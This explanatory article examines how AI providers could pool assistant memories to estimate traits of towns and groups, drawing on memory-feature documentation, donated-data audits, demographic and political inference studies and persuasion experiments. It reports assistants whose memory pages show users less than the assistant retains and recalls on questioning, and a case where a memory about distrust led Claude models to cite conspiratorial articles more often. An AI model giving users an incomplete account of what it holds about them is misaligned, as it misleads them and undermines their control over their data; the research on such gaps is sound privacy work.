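# What AI Providers Can Learn About Whole Populations From Pooled Assistant Memories

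## What an assistant's memory contains and who holds it

Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, stores or synthesises and carries into later conversations. A user who mentions once that she is vegetarian or looking for work doesn't have to explain it again. The company that runs the assistant, called the provider, holds the memories of all its users together. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that means hundreds of millions of people.

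Suppose a provider sorted its users by town and counted how many in each town have a memory that mentions debt, a religious faith or a political worry. The resulting table would have one row per town and no names. Each figure would be an aggregate, a number computed from many people's records that describes them as a group. If the provider then estimated how common debt is in a whole town, it would be making a population-level inference, which is an estimate about a group or region that is drawn from many people's data and may also describe people who supplied none. Providers do analyse conversations in bulk, but this table is hypothetical. How easily a provider could make it depends on the form memories take, which has changed a good deal since 2024.

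### From saved notes to background synthesis

ChatGPT's memory is the best documented. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post of June 2026, describes three stages. The feature launched in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added notes to the list during conversations, usually in response to a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It tended not to record anything without such a cue. The notes also went out of date, so the trip could still be listed as a future plan long after the user had returned.

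In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on the user's chat history and writes up whatever seems useful for later without the user asking. For about a year it ran alongside the saved notes because it did not work well enough alone. The system that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 relies on a much improved version of dreaming. It also revises old entries, so a trip planned for July is recorded as a past trip once the month is over. OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve this to non-paying users about fivefold, which made it practical to extend synthesised memory beyond subscribers. Including non-paying users matters for population estimates because subscribers are presumably a narrower slice of a country than users as a whole.

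An assistant's memory can draw on material the user never typed to it. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as sources.

### Defaults, and what the user can see

Most large assistants have memory on by default. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Replika and Grok as examples, and Mistral's assistant as the exception.

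ChatGPT users now get a memory summary page, which they can correct. OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, so to erase a fact, a user has to remove the memory, the chat and any file or connected app where the fact appears.

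Gemini's memory was on by default when it reached British users in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*. Users can view, edit and delete a memory summary. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers. The notice also states that users' Gemini settings do not control how Google processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

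Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes it as a list of topics that the user can read, edit or delete one at a time. As in ChatGPT, memories remain after the user deletes the chats they came from. But since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store health, ethnicity, religious belief or politics in memory unless the user opts in. It does not store some things at all, including immigration status and criminal history. If that default works as described, a table of religious belief by town built from Claude's memories would cover only the people who had opted in, though the chats themselves could still contain this information about others.

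Jarin and colleagues tested how much of an assistant's memory its user can see. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each and gave their details to five assistants in ordinary conversation during June and July 2026. They then compared what the memory page showed with the answers to direct questions about each attribute. On average, the questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the page showed. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. After the researchers deleted everything the settings let them delete, answers from all five assistants still revealed some of the facts, on average from about 2% for Claude to 18% for ChatGPT.

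The test used only two invented people, and the products have changed since. Anthropic introduced its default for sensitive topics afterwards, and Gemini had shown the researchers no stored memory in June and July. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to propagate, which could account for part of ChatGPT's figure. The general direction of the results is easier to believe than the exact numbers, because OpenAI acknowledges that its summary is incomplete.

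### What the memories of real users contain

A settings page shows only one person's memories. Two research teams wanted to see what memories contain across many people, so they asked ChatGPT users to donate their data.

Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Most lived in Europe and about a third in the United States, and all had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations. Participants obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and gave them to the researchers. The histories of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memories, and the other 15 had none. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "save" and found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had produced the other 96% without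 a detectable request.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled the contents. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of memories, and the specially protected kind, which includes data on health, religion and political opinion, in 7%. The shares were much higher when counted by person. Of the 65 people with memories, 91% had personal data on file and 54% had specially protected data.

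Health made up 61% of the protected memories. Political opinion made up about 2% and religion about 1%, or roughly three memories on politics and one or two on religion in the whole collection. Plain statements of faith or politics are therefore scarce, and a provider that relied on them would have little on each person. Three cases are far too few to extrapolate from, but if just one user in a hundred had a political note on file, a provider with 100 million users would still hold a million such notes.

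The other audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, is larger and rougher. Garimella started with about 1,200 donated ChatGPT histories, found at least one memory for 766 users, and used GPT-5 to label all 12,112 entries. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Locations appeared in 4.2%, occupations or employers in 5.8% and family details in 3.7%. Entries identifying people other than the user, such as children, spouses, colleagues and former partners, made up 5.8% and came from 205 users, more than one in four. The people identified had not agreed to be included, which is a problem for any protection based on consent. Only 0.6% of memories showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them.

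The difference between 0.6% here and 4% in the other audit is probably due to method. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, appear to have used the same donated collection as Garimella (they too report 766 users with memories), and they classed 4.6% of memories as requested by matching keywords. A keyword search can count an ordinary "note that" as an instruction, and it can miss a request in unusual words. All three counts still put the unrequested share above 95%. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saved memories depended on strong cues, unless a plain remark about oneself was often a strong enough cue.

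Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users, because both consist of people who knew how to export their data and were willing to share it. Zaman and Hoque report that their donors came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, another paid platform. They also describe software that replaced names and places with blank tokens as the files arrived. If Garimella counted locations after the same replacement, his figure of 4.2% is too low.

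The labels are also uncertain. When Dash and colleagues checked 100 memories, their two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time about personal data, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. Garimella calls his analysis a first pass whose results may not be fully correct. The figures are therefore not meaningful to two decimal places, but it seems safe to conclude that most memories are mundane, that sensitive ones are a minority of entries spread over a large share of people, and that users request very few of them.

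Repeating this work may be hard. Both audits covered the older list of saved notes, which OpenAI has since replaced as the default. Zaman and Hoque believe that the data users can export from ChatGPT no longer includes memory entries. Anthropic states that its exports do include them. If a provider's exports omit memory entries, only that provider can count them.

### Why a memory is easier to tabulate than a chat

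A provider already has the conversations, but memories are easier to analyze because much of the work of reading is already done. In Dash and colleagues' data, the memories were 2,050 short notes drawn from conversations that ran to 22,971 exchanges, full of code, drafts and half-finished questions. Someone counting the users in debt would have to interpret a long exchange about repayment dates, but would only have to label a note that the user is paying off a car loan.

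Garimella spent a few hours and less than $10 labelling his 766 users' files, or at most 1.3 cents per user. At that rate, labelling files of the same size for 100 million users would cost about $1.3 million.

Assistants' memories also tend to contain lasting information about users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that about half of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% contained a wish, preference or goal, and 14% an emotion. A goal recorded in March is likely to still hold in May, so a provider can pool notes written months apart and still describe roughly the same population. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points to a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, one person's stored memories arrive as a single block of pasted text, which describes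 itself as "a durable synthesis".

Few memories name a place, so a provider could not sort many users by town from the text alone, but it can do so with account data. Google stores a general location with each user's Gemini activity. This location covers an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, so the location alone does not identify who wrote a prompt, but it is precise enough to distinguish neighbouring towns or districts of a city.

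Summaries also introduce errors. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well the user's history supported each memory. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the assistant recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Zaman and Hoque describe memories that recorded passing symptoms as lasting conditions. Pooling many records tends to cancel out random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the software regularly records a bad month as a lasting debt problem, the debt figure will be too high in every town, although the ranking of towns might still be correct.

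### Three kinds of disclosure

A table with no names in it can still give people away. Statisticians who work on confidentiality distinguish three ways in which this happens.

Identity disclosure occurs when someone links a record to a particular person. For example, a provider might strip the names from its memories, but a colleague could still recognise the man in a file that describes a senior engineer at a named firm in Berlin whose wife is expecting their second child. Garimella assessed this risk using whole files instead of single notes. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, he rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk.

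Attribute disclosure occurs when someone learns a fact about a particular person, with or without finding that person's record. For example, a table might show that all nine users who teach at a village school have memories mentioning debt. Anyone who knows that a certain teacher there uses the assistant would then know that she is in debt.

Inferential disclosure occurs when statistics let someone guess a fact about a person much more accurately than before. If 70% of users in a district have memories about money trouble, a lender may assume that an applicant from that district has money trouble too, even if she has never opened the assistant. Withholding small counts would have protected the teacher but doesn't protect the applicant, because the lender's guess is based on a large and possibly accurate figure, and she has no record to remove.

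## How pooled memories become estimates about a region or a group

To estimate how many people in a city are worried about debt, including people who have never used the assistant, a provider would first label each user's memories and infer missing facts, such as the user's age. It would then add up the labels by place or group, correct for differences between its users and the city's residents, and apply the corrected rates to residents it has no records for. Researchers have tried the early steps on donated chats, and pollsters routinely take the later ones. Each step introduces its own errors, and adding more users reduces only some of them.

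### Labelling and counting

A language model can label the notes by answering a fixed question about each one, such as whether it mentions debt. Garimella showed that this is cheap, but its accuracy depends heavily on the question. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, sort the conversations into work, coursework and personal. One of the researchers labelled 194 of them by hand without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched for 88%.

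The model did worse at identifying "expressing" conversations, in which the user shares feelings or reflections. It found 78% of the conversations that the human reader had put in this class, but only 35% of those it picked out belonged there. At those rates it picks out more than twice as many conversations as it should, so a reported share of 20% would mean a true share of about 9%. The researchers attributed the errors to conversations in which the user disclosed something personal and then asked for help with it. Notes about debt would raise the same difficulty, since a user who wants to clear a car loan by June could be worried or merely organised.

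The provider should then count people instead of notes, because some people leave far more notes than others. The middle half of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants had between 15 and 193 conversations each. Even when the provider counts people, a town of heavy users would look more indebted than a town of light users with the same debts, because someone with 193 conversations has had many more chances to mention a loan than someone with 15. A user with no note about debt may still be in debt, since plenty of people never mention it.

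### Working out who the users are

Memories rarely contain the facts a provider needs to sort people into groups. Account data can supply a rough location, but age and gender are harder to determine. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million donated ChatGPT messages. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education, but only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender.

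Zaman and Garimella then tested whether Llama 3.3, an openly available general-purpose model from Meta, could infer these facts from the rest of people's messages. They used the histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, who had given their age, gender and country in a survey. Before the model read the histories, a filter screened out explicit self-descriptions, such as "I am a single mom of two". They describe the filter both as dropping such messages and as dropping everyone who wrote one. The first seems more likely, because the typical donor had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their messages.

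The study first scored Llama's guesses leniently. Llama guessed up to twenty times per person, starting with the first 5% of the messages and adding 5% each time, and the researchers stopped at the first correct guess. A model that wavered between "man" and "woman" would nearly always have been marked correct. This procedure produced weighted F1 scores of 0.84 for age, 0.90 for gender and 0.88 for country, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of a model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members that it finds, and the weighted version averages the groups' scores, giving larger groups more weight. With a single guess from each full history, the scores for age and gender were much lower.

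| | Always guessing the commonest answer | One guess from the full history | First correct guess out of up to twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The single-guess scores are the relevant ones for a provider, which wouldn't know which of several guesses was right. Country remained easy to guess from language and local references, such as Portuguese for Brazil and questions about an Indian entrance exam for India.

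For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories, the kind of data advertisers have used to profile people for two decades. ChatGPT histories gave the best predictions of age, scoring 0.54, against 0.49 for YouTube searches, 0.44 for Google searches and 0.39 for videos watched. For gender, all four scored between 0.86 and 0.90, but 174 of the 212 were men, so guessing "man" every time would have scored about 0.74. Under the lenient procedure, ChatGPT histories were also best for predicting education and voting preference, while Google searches were best for income and YouTube searches for religion. Chats therefore seem about as revealing as searches, though they reveal somewhat different traits.

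Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified 165 of 360 women as men, but only 56 of 697 men as women. In explaining its guesses, it cited programming and finance as signs of a man, fluent English without local detail as a sign of an American, and familiarity with modern software as a sign of youth. Such explanations don't reliably show how a model reaches its answer, but the errors are consistent with them. Llama correctly identified 95% of the Indian users and 53% of the Pakistani ones. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket.

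Lopsided errors like these do not average out. Women made up 34% of the participants, but counting Llama's usable guesses would give 23%. A provider could probably do better, because much stronger models now exist. A provider that asks for a date of birth at sign-up also wouldn't have to guess ages. But the study used whole chats, and a short list of memories gives a model less information.

### Correcting for who uses the assistant

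Once the provider has sorted its users into groups, it can correct for their make-up by post-stratification, which means reweighting an unrepresentative sample to match the known make-up of the population, usually taken from a census. For example, if people under 40 are 40% of a city's residents but 70% of the assistant's users, and worry about debt is more common among the young, the unweighted data would overstate how common that worry is in the city.

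| Age | Share of users | Share of residents | Users with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| 40 and over | 30% | 60% | 40% |

Counting every user equally gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. Weighting each age group by its share of residents instead gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, which is no longer a majority.

The same calculation extends the estimate to people who never used the assistant. If the city has one million residents and 300,000 of them are users, then 162,000 users have the trait. The corrected figure of 48% implies that 480,000 residents have it, so 318,000 of them, about two-thirds, have supplied no data. The provider can estimate how many of these people there are and how many are 40 or over, although it cannot name them.

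This assumes that users and non-users of the same age are alike, which may well be false. Perhaps older people use an assistant partly because they have money problems. If 40% of older users had the trait but only 30% of older non-users did, the true figure for the city would be about 43%, and the corrected estimate would still be 5 points too high.

The provider could weight by more characteristics, such as education and income, but it would need to know or infer each one for every user and know the population's make-up in the same detail. Wrong inferences would make the weights wrong. With Llama's guesses, for example, the oldest group would contain no correctly identified users to give more weight to.

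A sample can also be skewed in ways that have little to do with age or gender. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited participants on a site where people do paid online work. Ways of earning money online made up nearly 6% of conversations in India and in Pakistan, and the researchers suspect that recruiting there inflated the figure. Weighting by age wouldn't correct this, because participants of every age had signed up for online work.

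### Why more users do not cure bias

There is an exact formula for the damage that such selection does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that when an analyst uses the average of any dataset to estimate the average of a population, the error is the product of three quantities:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

The correlation is measured across the whole population, between having the trait and being recorded in the data. It is positive if people with the trait are more likely to be recorded. The term f is the fraction of the population that the data covers. The standard deviation measures how much the trait varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no trait, it has a maximum of 0.5, which occurs when half the population has the trait.

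The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data were gathered. The average among recorded people differs from the average among everyone by the covariance between being recorded and having the trait, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations. Being recorded is a yes-or-no variable, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the formula's middle term.

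In the earlier example of a city of one million with 300,000 users, if half the residents have the trait and the correlation is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × √(0.7 / 0.3) × 0.5, or about 0.038. The provider would then report 53.8% instead of 50%. A correlation this small means that 32.3% of the people with the trait use the assistant, compared with 27.7% of the people without it.

The usual margin of error, which assumes a random sample, would be about 0.2 points for 300,000 people. An error of 3.8 points is typical of a random sample of only about 171. Meng calls this number the effective sample size. It is very nearly f / (1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation, where f is the fraction of the population who are users. Here that is 0.43 / 0.0025. The result depends on the fraction rather than the number of users, so a provider with 18 million users in a country of 60 million, with the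 same correlation, would also have the equivalent of 171 respondents.

The error in a provider's estimates would therefore depend mostly on the correlation, which differs from trait to trait. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 survey. With a correlation of that size, the estimate for the city would be off by only 0.4 points, making it as accurate as one from a random sample of about 17,000 people. But the provider cannot calculate the correlation from its own records, because it has no data on the people missing from them. It needs an outside benchmark, such as an official register or a small random survey.

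Official vaccination records provided such a benchmark in 2021. Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared them with a survey of Facebook users that drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May, the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points, while a far smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos was much less biased. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that in India, 25,000 responses to an online survey in a typical week were only as accurate as a random sample of two people. A conventional survey of about 2,700 people was only as accurate as a random sample of nine, so careful design did not guarantee a good estimate either.

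*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, argues that no single number can measure a survey's fitness for every purpose. For deciding where to send resources, it puts the survey's effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This is plausible where the bias is similar everywhere, because such a bias preserves the ranking of districts and the change from one month to the next.

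### What memories add to polls

Pooled conversations can reveal subjects that a pollster would not have thought to ask about, because people choose what to discuss with an assistant. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to group conversations by similarity, without a preset list of topics. The largest group in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2% of conversations. In Brazil, self-reflection and emotional matters made up 5.5%, and they did not reach the top fifteen in any of the other three countries. A questionnaire written for all four countries might well have missed both. The researchers caution that such differences may reflect who took part in each country more than the countries themselves.

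A provider can also follow the same people over time. Many polls question new people in each round, so an apparent change may only reflect who answered. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of "expressing" conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and went up for 81% of the users. Newcomers cannot explain the rise because the same people appear in both periods, but changes in ChatGPT could, since newer versions may draw out more personal talk.

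Pooled memories probably have their largest advantage over polls in small areas. In a country of 60 million, a national poll of 1,000 people would include on average one person from a town of 60,000. A provider with 30% coverage would have 18,000 users there, enough to produce figures for single neighbourhoods or for the town's teachers. Random error would be small even at that level, but the bias from users being unlike other residents might not be, and it could differ between a university town and a retirement town. A ranking of towns would then partly reflect these differences in bias.

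### What memories distort

Meng's formula gives the true error only if the recorded values are accurate. The accuracy of memories is doubtful, because a debt reaches the provider's table only if the user mentions it and the assistant notes it. Suppose 30% of users in each of two towns are in debt. If the assistant has noted the debts of 20% of debtors in one town and 30% in the other, the table will show debt rates of 6% and 9%.

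What people disclose seems to vary by country. Among the messages in which Zaman and Garimella found personal information, 17% of those from Brazil and 5% of those from Nigeria concerned mood, personality or state of mind. A table of stress by country built from such messages would partly measure how readily people talk about stress.

The provider decides what its assistant keeps and can change the rules at any time. When OpenAI replaced saved notes with background synthesis, or when Anthropic stopped storing religious belief by default, the number of memories on some subjects could have risen or fallen sharply without any change in users' lives. Such a change could also affect some groups more than others. Zaman and Hoque found no significant demographic differences in how often users had asked for a memory, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show which facts the assistant passed over.

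Fiction and roleplay can also end up in the notes. In one case from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT stored a note that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The person was presumably a character, but software that counts occupations could count them as a real creative director. Another user was building a model of a political system, and ChatGPT noted that the user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". Without the last three words, the note would seem to describe a change to a real government.

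People also use assistants on behalf of others. A debt adviser who drafts letters for clients could look deep in debt, and a nurse who asks about insulin could look diabetic. Work and personal conversations are hard for software to tell apart. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's hand check, the most common mistake in sorting by purpose was labelling a personal conversation as work. Shared accounts cause a related problem, because a couple who use one subscription are treated as a single user with one age and one gender, and their worries are combined.

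### Errors that differ between groups

A labelling error that is more common in one group than another can create a false difference between them. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two language groups have a memory about debt, and that the labelling model wrongly flags 5% of the others in both groups. It correctly flags 90% of the real cases in the first language but only 60% in the second. The table will show 22% for the first group (0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%) and 16% for the second (0.6 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%). Adding more users would not remove this false 6-point gap, but would make the provider more confident in it.

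Some evidence suggests that accuracy does vary in this way. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the labels for work, coursework and personal use, the model was right 94% of the time for India and 84% for Nigeria. They checked only about 50 conversations per country, so the gap could be due to chance. Accuracy may also vary with language. In India, 89% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, but only 69% of "expressing" ones were. A labelling model that works best in English would therefore be least accurate on the most personal material.

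The provider can correct these errors by having people label a random sample of memories from each group, measuring how often the model misses real cases and raises false alarms in that group, and adjusting the group's figure. For the second group above, the provider would subtract the 5% false alarm rate from the measured 16%, then divide by the gap between the 60% detection rate and the false alarm rate, which gives the true 20% (11% / 55%). A single labeled sample of all users would not be enough, because it would yield one average correction for both groups.

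Mistakes about who belongs to a group are harder to notice, particularly when the trait being measured causes them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men have memories about programming, a gap of 20 points. If the model counts 200 of the female programmers as men, then 100 of the 800 people it counts as women will be programmers (12.5%), compared with 700 of the 1,200 it counts as men (58%). The gap has more than doubled, and the provider's table appears to confirm the stereotype that the model used to sort people. Checking the programming labels by hand would not reveal the problem, because they could all be correct. The provider would have to compare the inferred genders with what users themselves report.

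## Estimating and using political dispositions

A provider could estimate people's politics with the same steps it would use for debt, but it would first have to decide what to estimate. A party preference or a vote is a choice between a few options, and official results record the totals for every district. A position is a view on one issue, such as whether the state should cap rents. A disposition is a lasting tendency that supporters of different parties can share, such as distrust of institutions, a sense of grievance or openness to persuasion.

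### What would count as evidence

Few memories in Dash and colleagues' collection stated a political opinion outright. Zaman and Garimella found political views in 1.5% of the messages that contained personal information, or roughly one in 200 of all messages. Politics is more common as a subject. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), 3.5% of 42,300 American conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, were substantially political. Even so, a provider would have to guess most users' party from notes about other things, such as their work, faith or hobbies. It could compare its total guesses for each district with the official result, but wrong guesses in opposite directions cancel out. To test the individual guesses, it would have to ask a sample of users how they voted.

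Requests can also reveal political positions more directly. Someone who wants help with a letter opposing a new housing estate probably opposes the estate, unless the letter is a school exercise. Providers could check these inferred positions against a random survey on the same issue, but the two would match only loosely, since a person can oppose one estate and still tell a pollster that the country should build more homes.

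Evidence of a disposition would be spread over many notes. One might record that the user doubts official statistics, another that he feels passed over at work. Elections don't measure distrust, so the provider would have to check its estimates against survey answers about trust. Estimates of openness to persuasion are even harder to check, because they predict how someone would react. The provider would have to try to persuade a random sample of users and see whether those it had marked as persuadable changed their views more than the rest.

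### Facebook Likes and Xbox polls

People were inferring politics from unrelated behaviour before chatbots existed. *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the researchers' statistical model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They had to train it on volunteers whose politics they already knew.

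*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2015) showed how much statistical correction can improve estimates from a very skewed sample. During the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, about 346,000 people answered polls on Microsoft's Xbox game console. Men made up 93% of them, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The uncorrected answers put Mitt Romney well ahead of Barack Obama, who won the election.

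The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Most cells had few or no respondents, so they fitted a model that estimates each cell partly from similar ones. They then combined the cell estimates by post-stratification. The corrected figures were close to the leading poll averages.

This is encouraging for anyone with a large but unrepresentative set of users, but the Xbox players had told the researchers the most useful facts: their party, past vote and current choice. An assistant's provider would usually have to infer all three, so it would be using some guesses to correct others.

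### Guessing party from conversation

Language models have made it easier to guess people's politics because they need no training on people whose politics are known. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats from Debate.org and on about 2,000 Reddit users. For each text, the model guessed the writer's party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each person the party that the model guessed most often in that person's highest-confidence texts.

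Using only texts on subjects other than politics, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit (chance is about 0.5). Single texts were much less informative, and the score on nonpolitical Reddit texts fell to 0.61. Religious debates were nearly as revealing as political ones (0.74 against 0.75), while sport, music and fashion revealed less. The model also used cultural references that have become partisan, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

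These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The Reddit users' comments had been well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum, so these users were committed partisans. Neither sample included anyone without a party. People arguing in public also write differently from people asking an assistant for help with a spreadsheet.

Even a model that infers party affiliation fairly accurately will distort comparisons between districts. Suppose it identifies 70% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats correctly. A district that is 60% Republican will appear to be 54% Republican (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%), and one that is 40% Republican will appear to be 46%, so the 20-point gap between them will appear to be 8 points. The provider could correct for this if it knew the error rates, but those might differ between districts.

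Two studies have used private conversations with a chatbot. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then used two models to describe each student's political views from those conversations. The students rated the description from GPT-4.1 Mini as accurate in 71% of cases and the one from Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Some of the shortfall came from cases where the model gave no guess. A vague description can seem accurate to almost anyone, so these ratings are a weaker test than a recorded vote.

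Zaman and Garimella had Llama guess whether each of 212 people in India had supported the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 general election. It scored 0.52 from ChatGPT histories, 0.46 from Google searches and 0.29 from YouTube viewing. The 0.52 is hard to interpret because they give no chance baseline for votes, and a model that always named the most popular party might have come close.

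Both studies used full conversations. No published study seems to have estimated votes, positions or dispositions from a commercial assistant's stored memories, or checked such estimates against election results.

### A poll that asked nobody anything

The closest thing to an election forecast from pooled memories used posts on X. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) ran five polls during the 2024 US presidential campaign without asking anyone questions. He selected users who had recently posted about the candidates or trending topics, and gave their profiles and posts to GPT-4o. The model filled in a form for each user, including age, sex, income, 2020 vote and likely 2024 vote. Cerina then applied the same kind of correction as the Xbox researchers. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have included the election result.

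The final poll covered 1,054 users and picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC), missing only Nevada. That is only five more than the 45 that repeating the 2020 result would have got right, and the poll gained those five by identifying five of the six states that changed hands. Its estimates of the gap between the parties had a typical error of 7.3 points across all the states, and its 90% uncertainty ranges contained the true gap only 61% of the time.

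In the seven closely fought states, the typical error was about 3 points. Donald Trump won those states by between about 1 and 5.5 points, so the error was as large as many of the margins the poll was meant to measure. The poll's ranking of the seven states was also negatively correlated with the real one. Cerina attributes part of the problem to the poll missing Hispanic voters' move towards the Republicans.

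With millions of users, a provider could estimate political dispositions in areas much smaller than a state. But a model that predicts Hispanic voters' behavior from outdated patterns in its training data will make the same error for a million of them.

### What a provider or a campaign could do with the estimates

Forecasting is the simplest use. A provider could sell forecasts, trade on them or keep them private. A campaign with access to the same figures could use them to decide which districts to visit and which issues to raise there. It could also test messages by tracking which arguments users repeat or reject in later conversations. The provider could also change what its assistant tells people in a particular region. No provider has disclosed using memories for any of these purposes.

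Changing the answers would be technically easy, because memories already affect them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it remarks by invented people that hinted at political views without stating them. ChatGPT's answers followed the views it inferred.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured how a one-line memory about the user affects the sources that models cite. He asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the same ten search results for each question and varying only the memory. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three sources cited to the right, by the equivalent of swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat had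 a smaller effect that could have been chance. Memories that the user was a professor or an estate agent, jobs that lean Democratic and Republican respectively in the US, had no clear effect, so the models did not seem to act on a weak political hint.

The result for distrust is more worrying. Hagar used a memory that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It moved the cited sources to the right about as much as the Republican memory did, and it raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The whole increase came from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's models never cited them. Citing an article does not mean endorsing it, and Hagar ran the models in his own software instead of the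 companies' apps.

Regional differences could therefore arise without anyone planning them. If 30% of users in one region and 10% in another had a memory like this, the first region's answers would cite such articles about 1.3 points more often (20% of 6.3). This difference is small, but a provider that knew about it could increase or remove it.

### How little personalisation adds

The largest test so far gives little support to the usual fear about political data, that a machine which knows someone well can talk them into anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes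 on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Conversations with the best model moved opinion by almost 12 points, and in one of the three experiments between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. They also trained models on opinions combined with nine facts such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points across all methods and no more than 1 point with any single method, which was less than other changes added.

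| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
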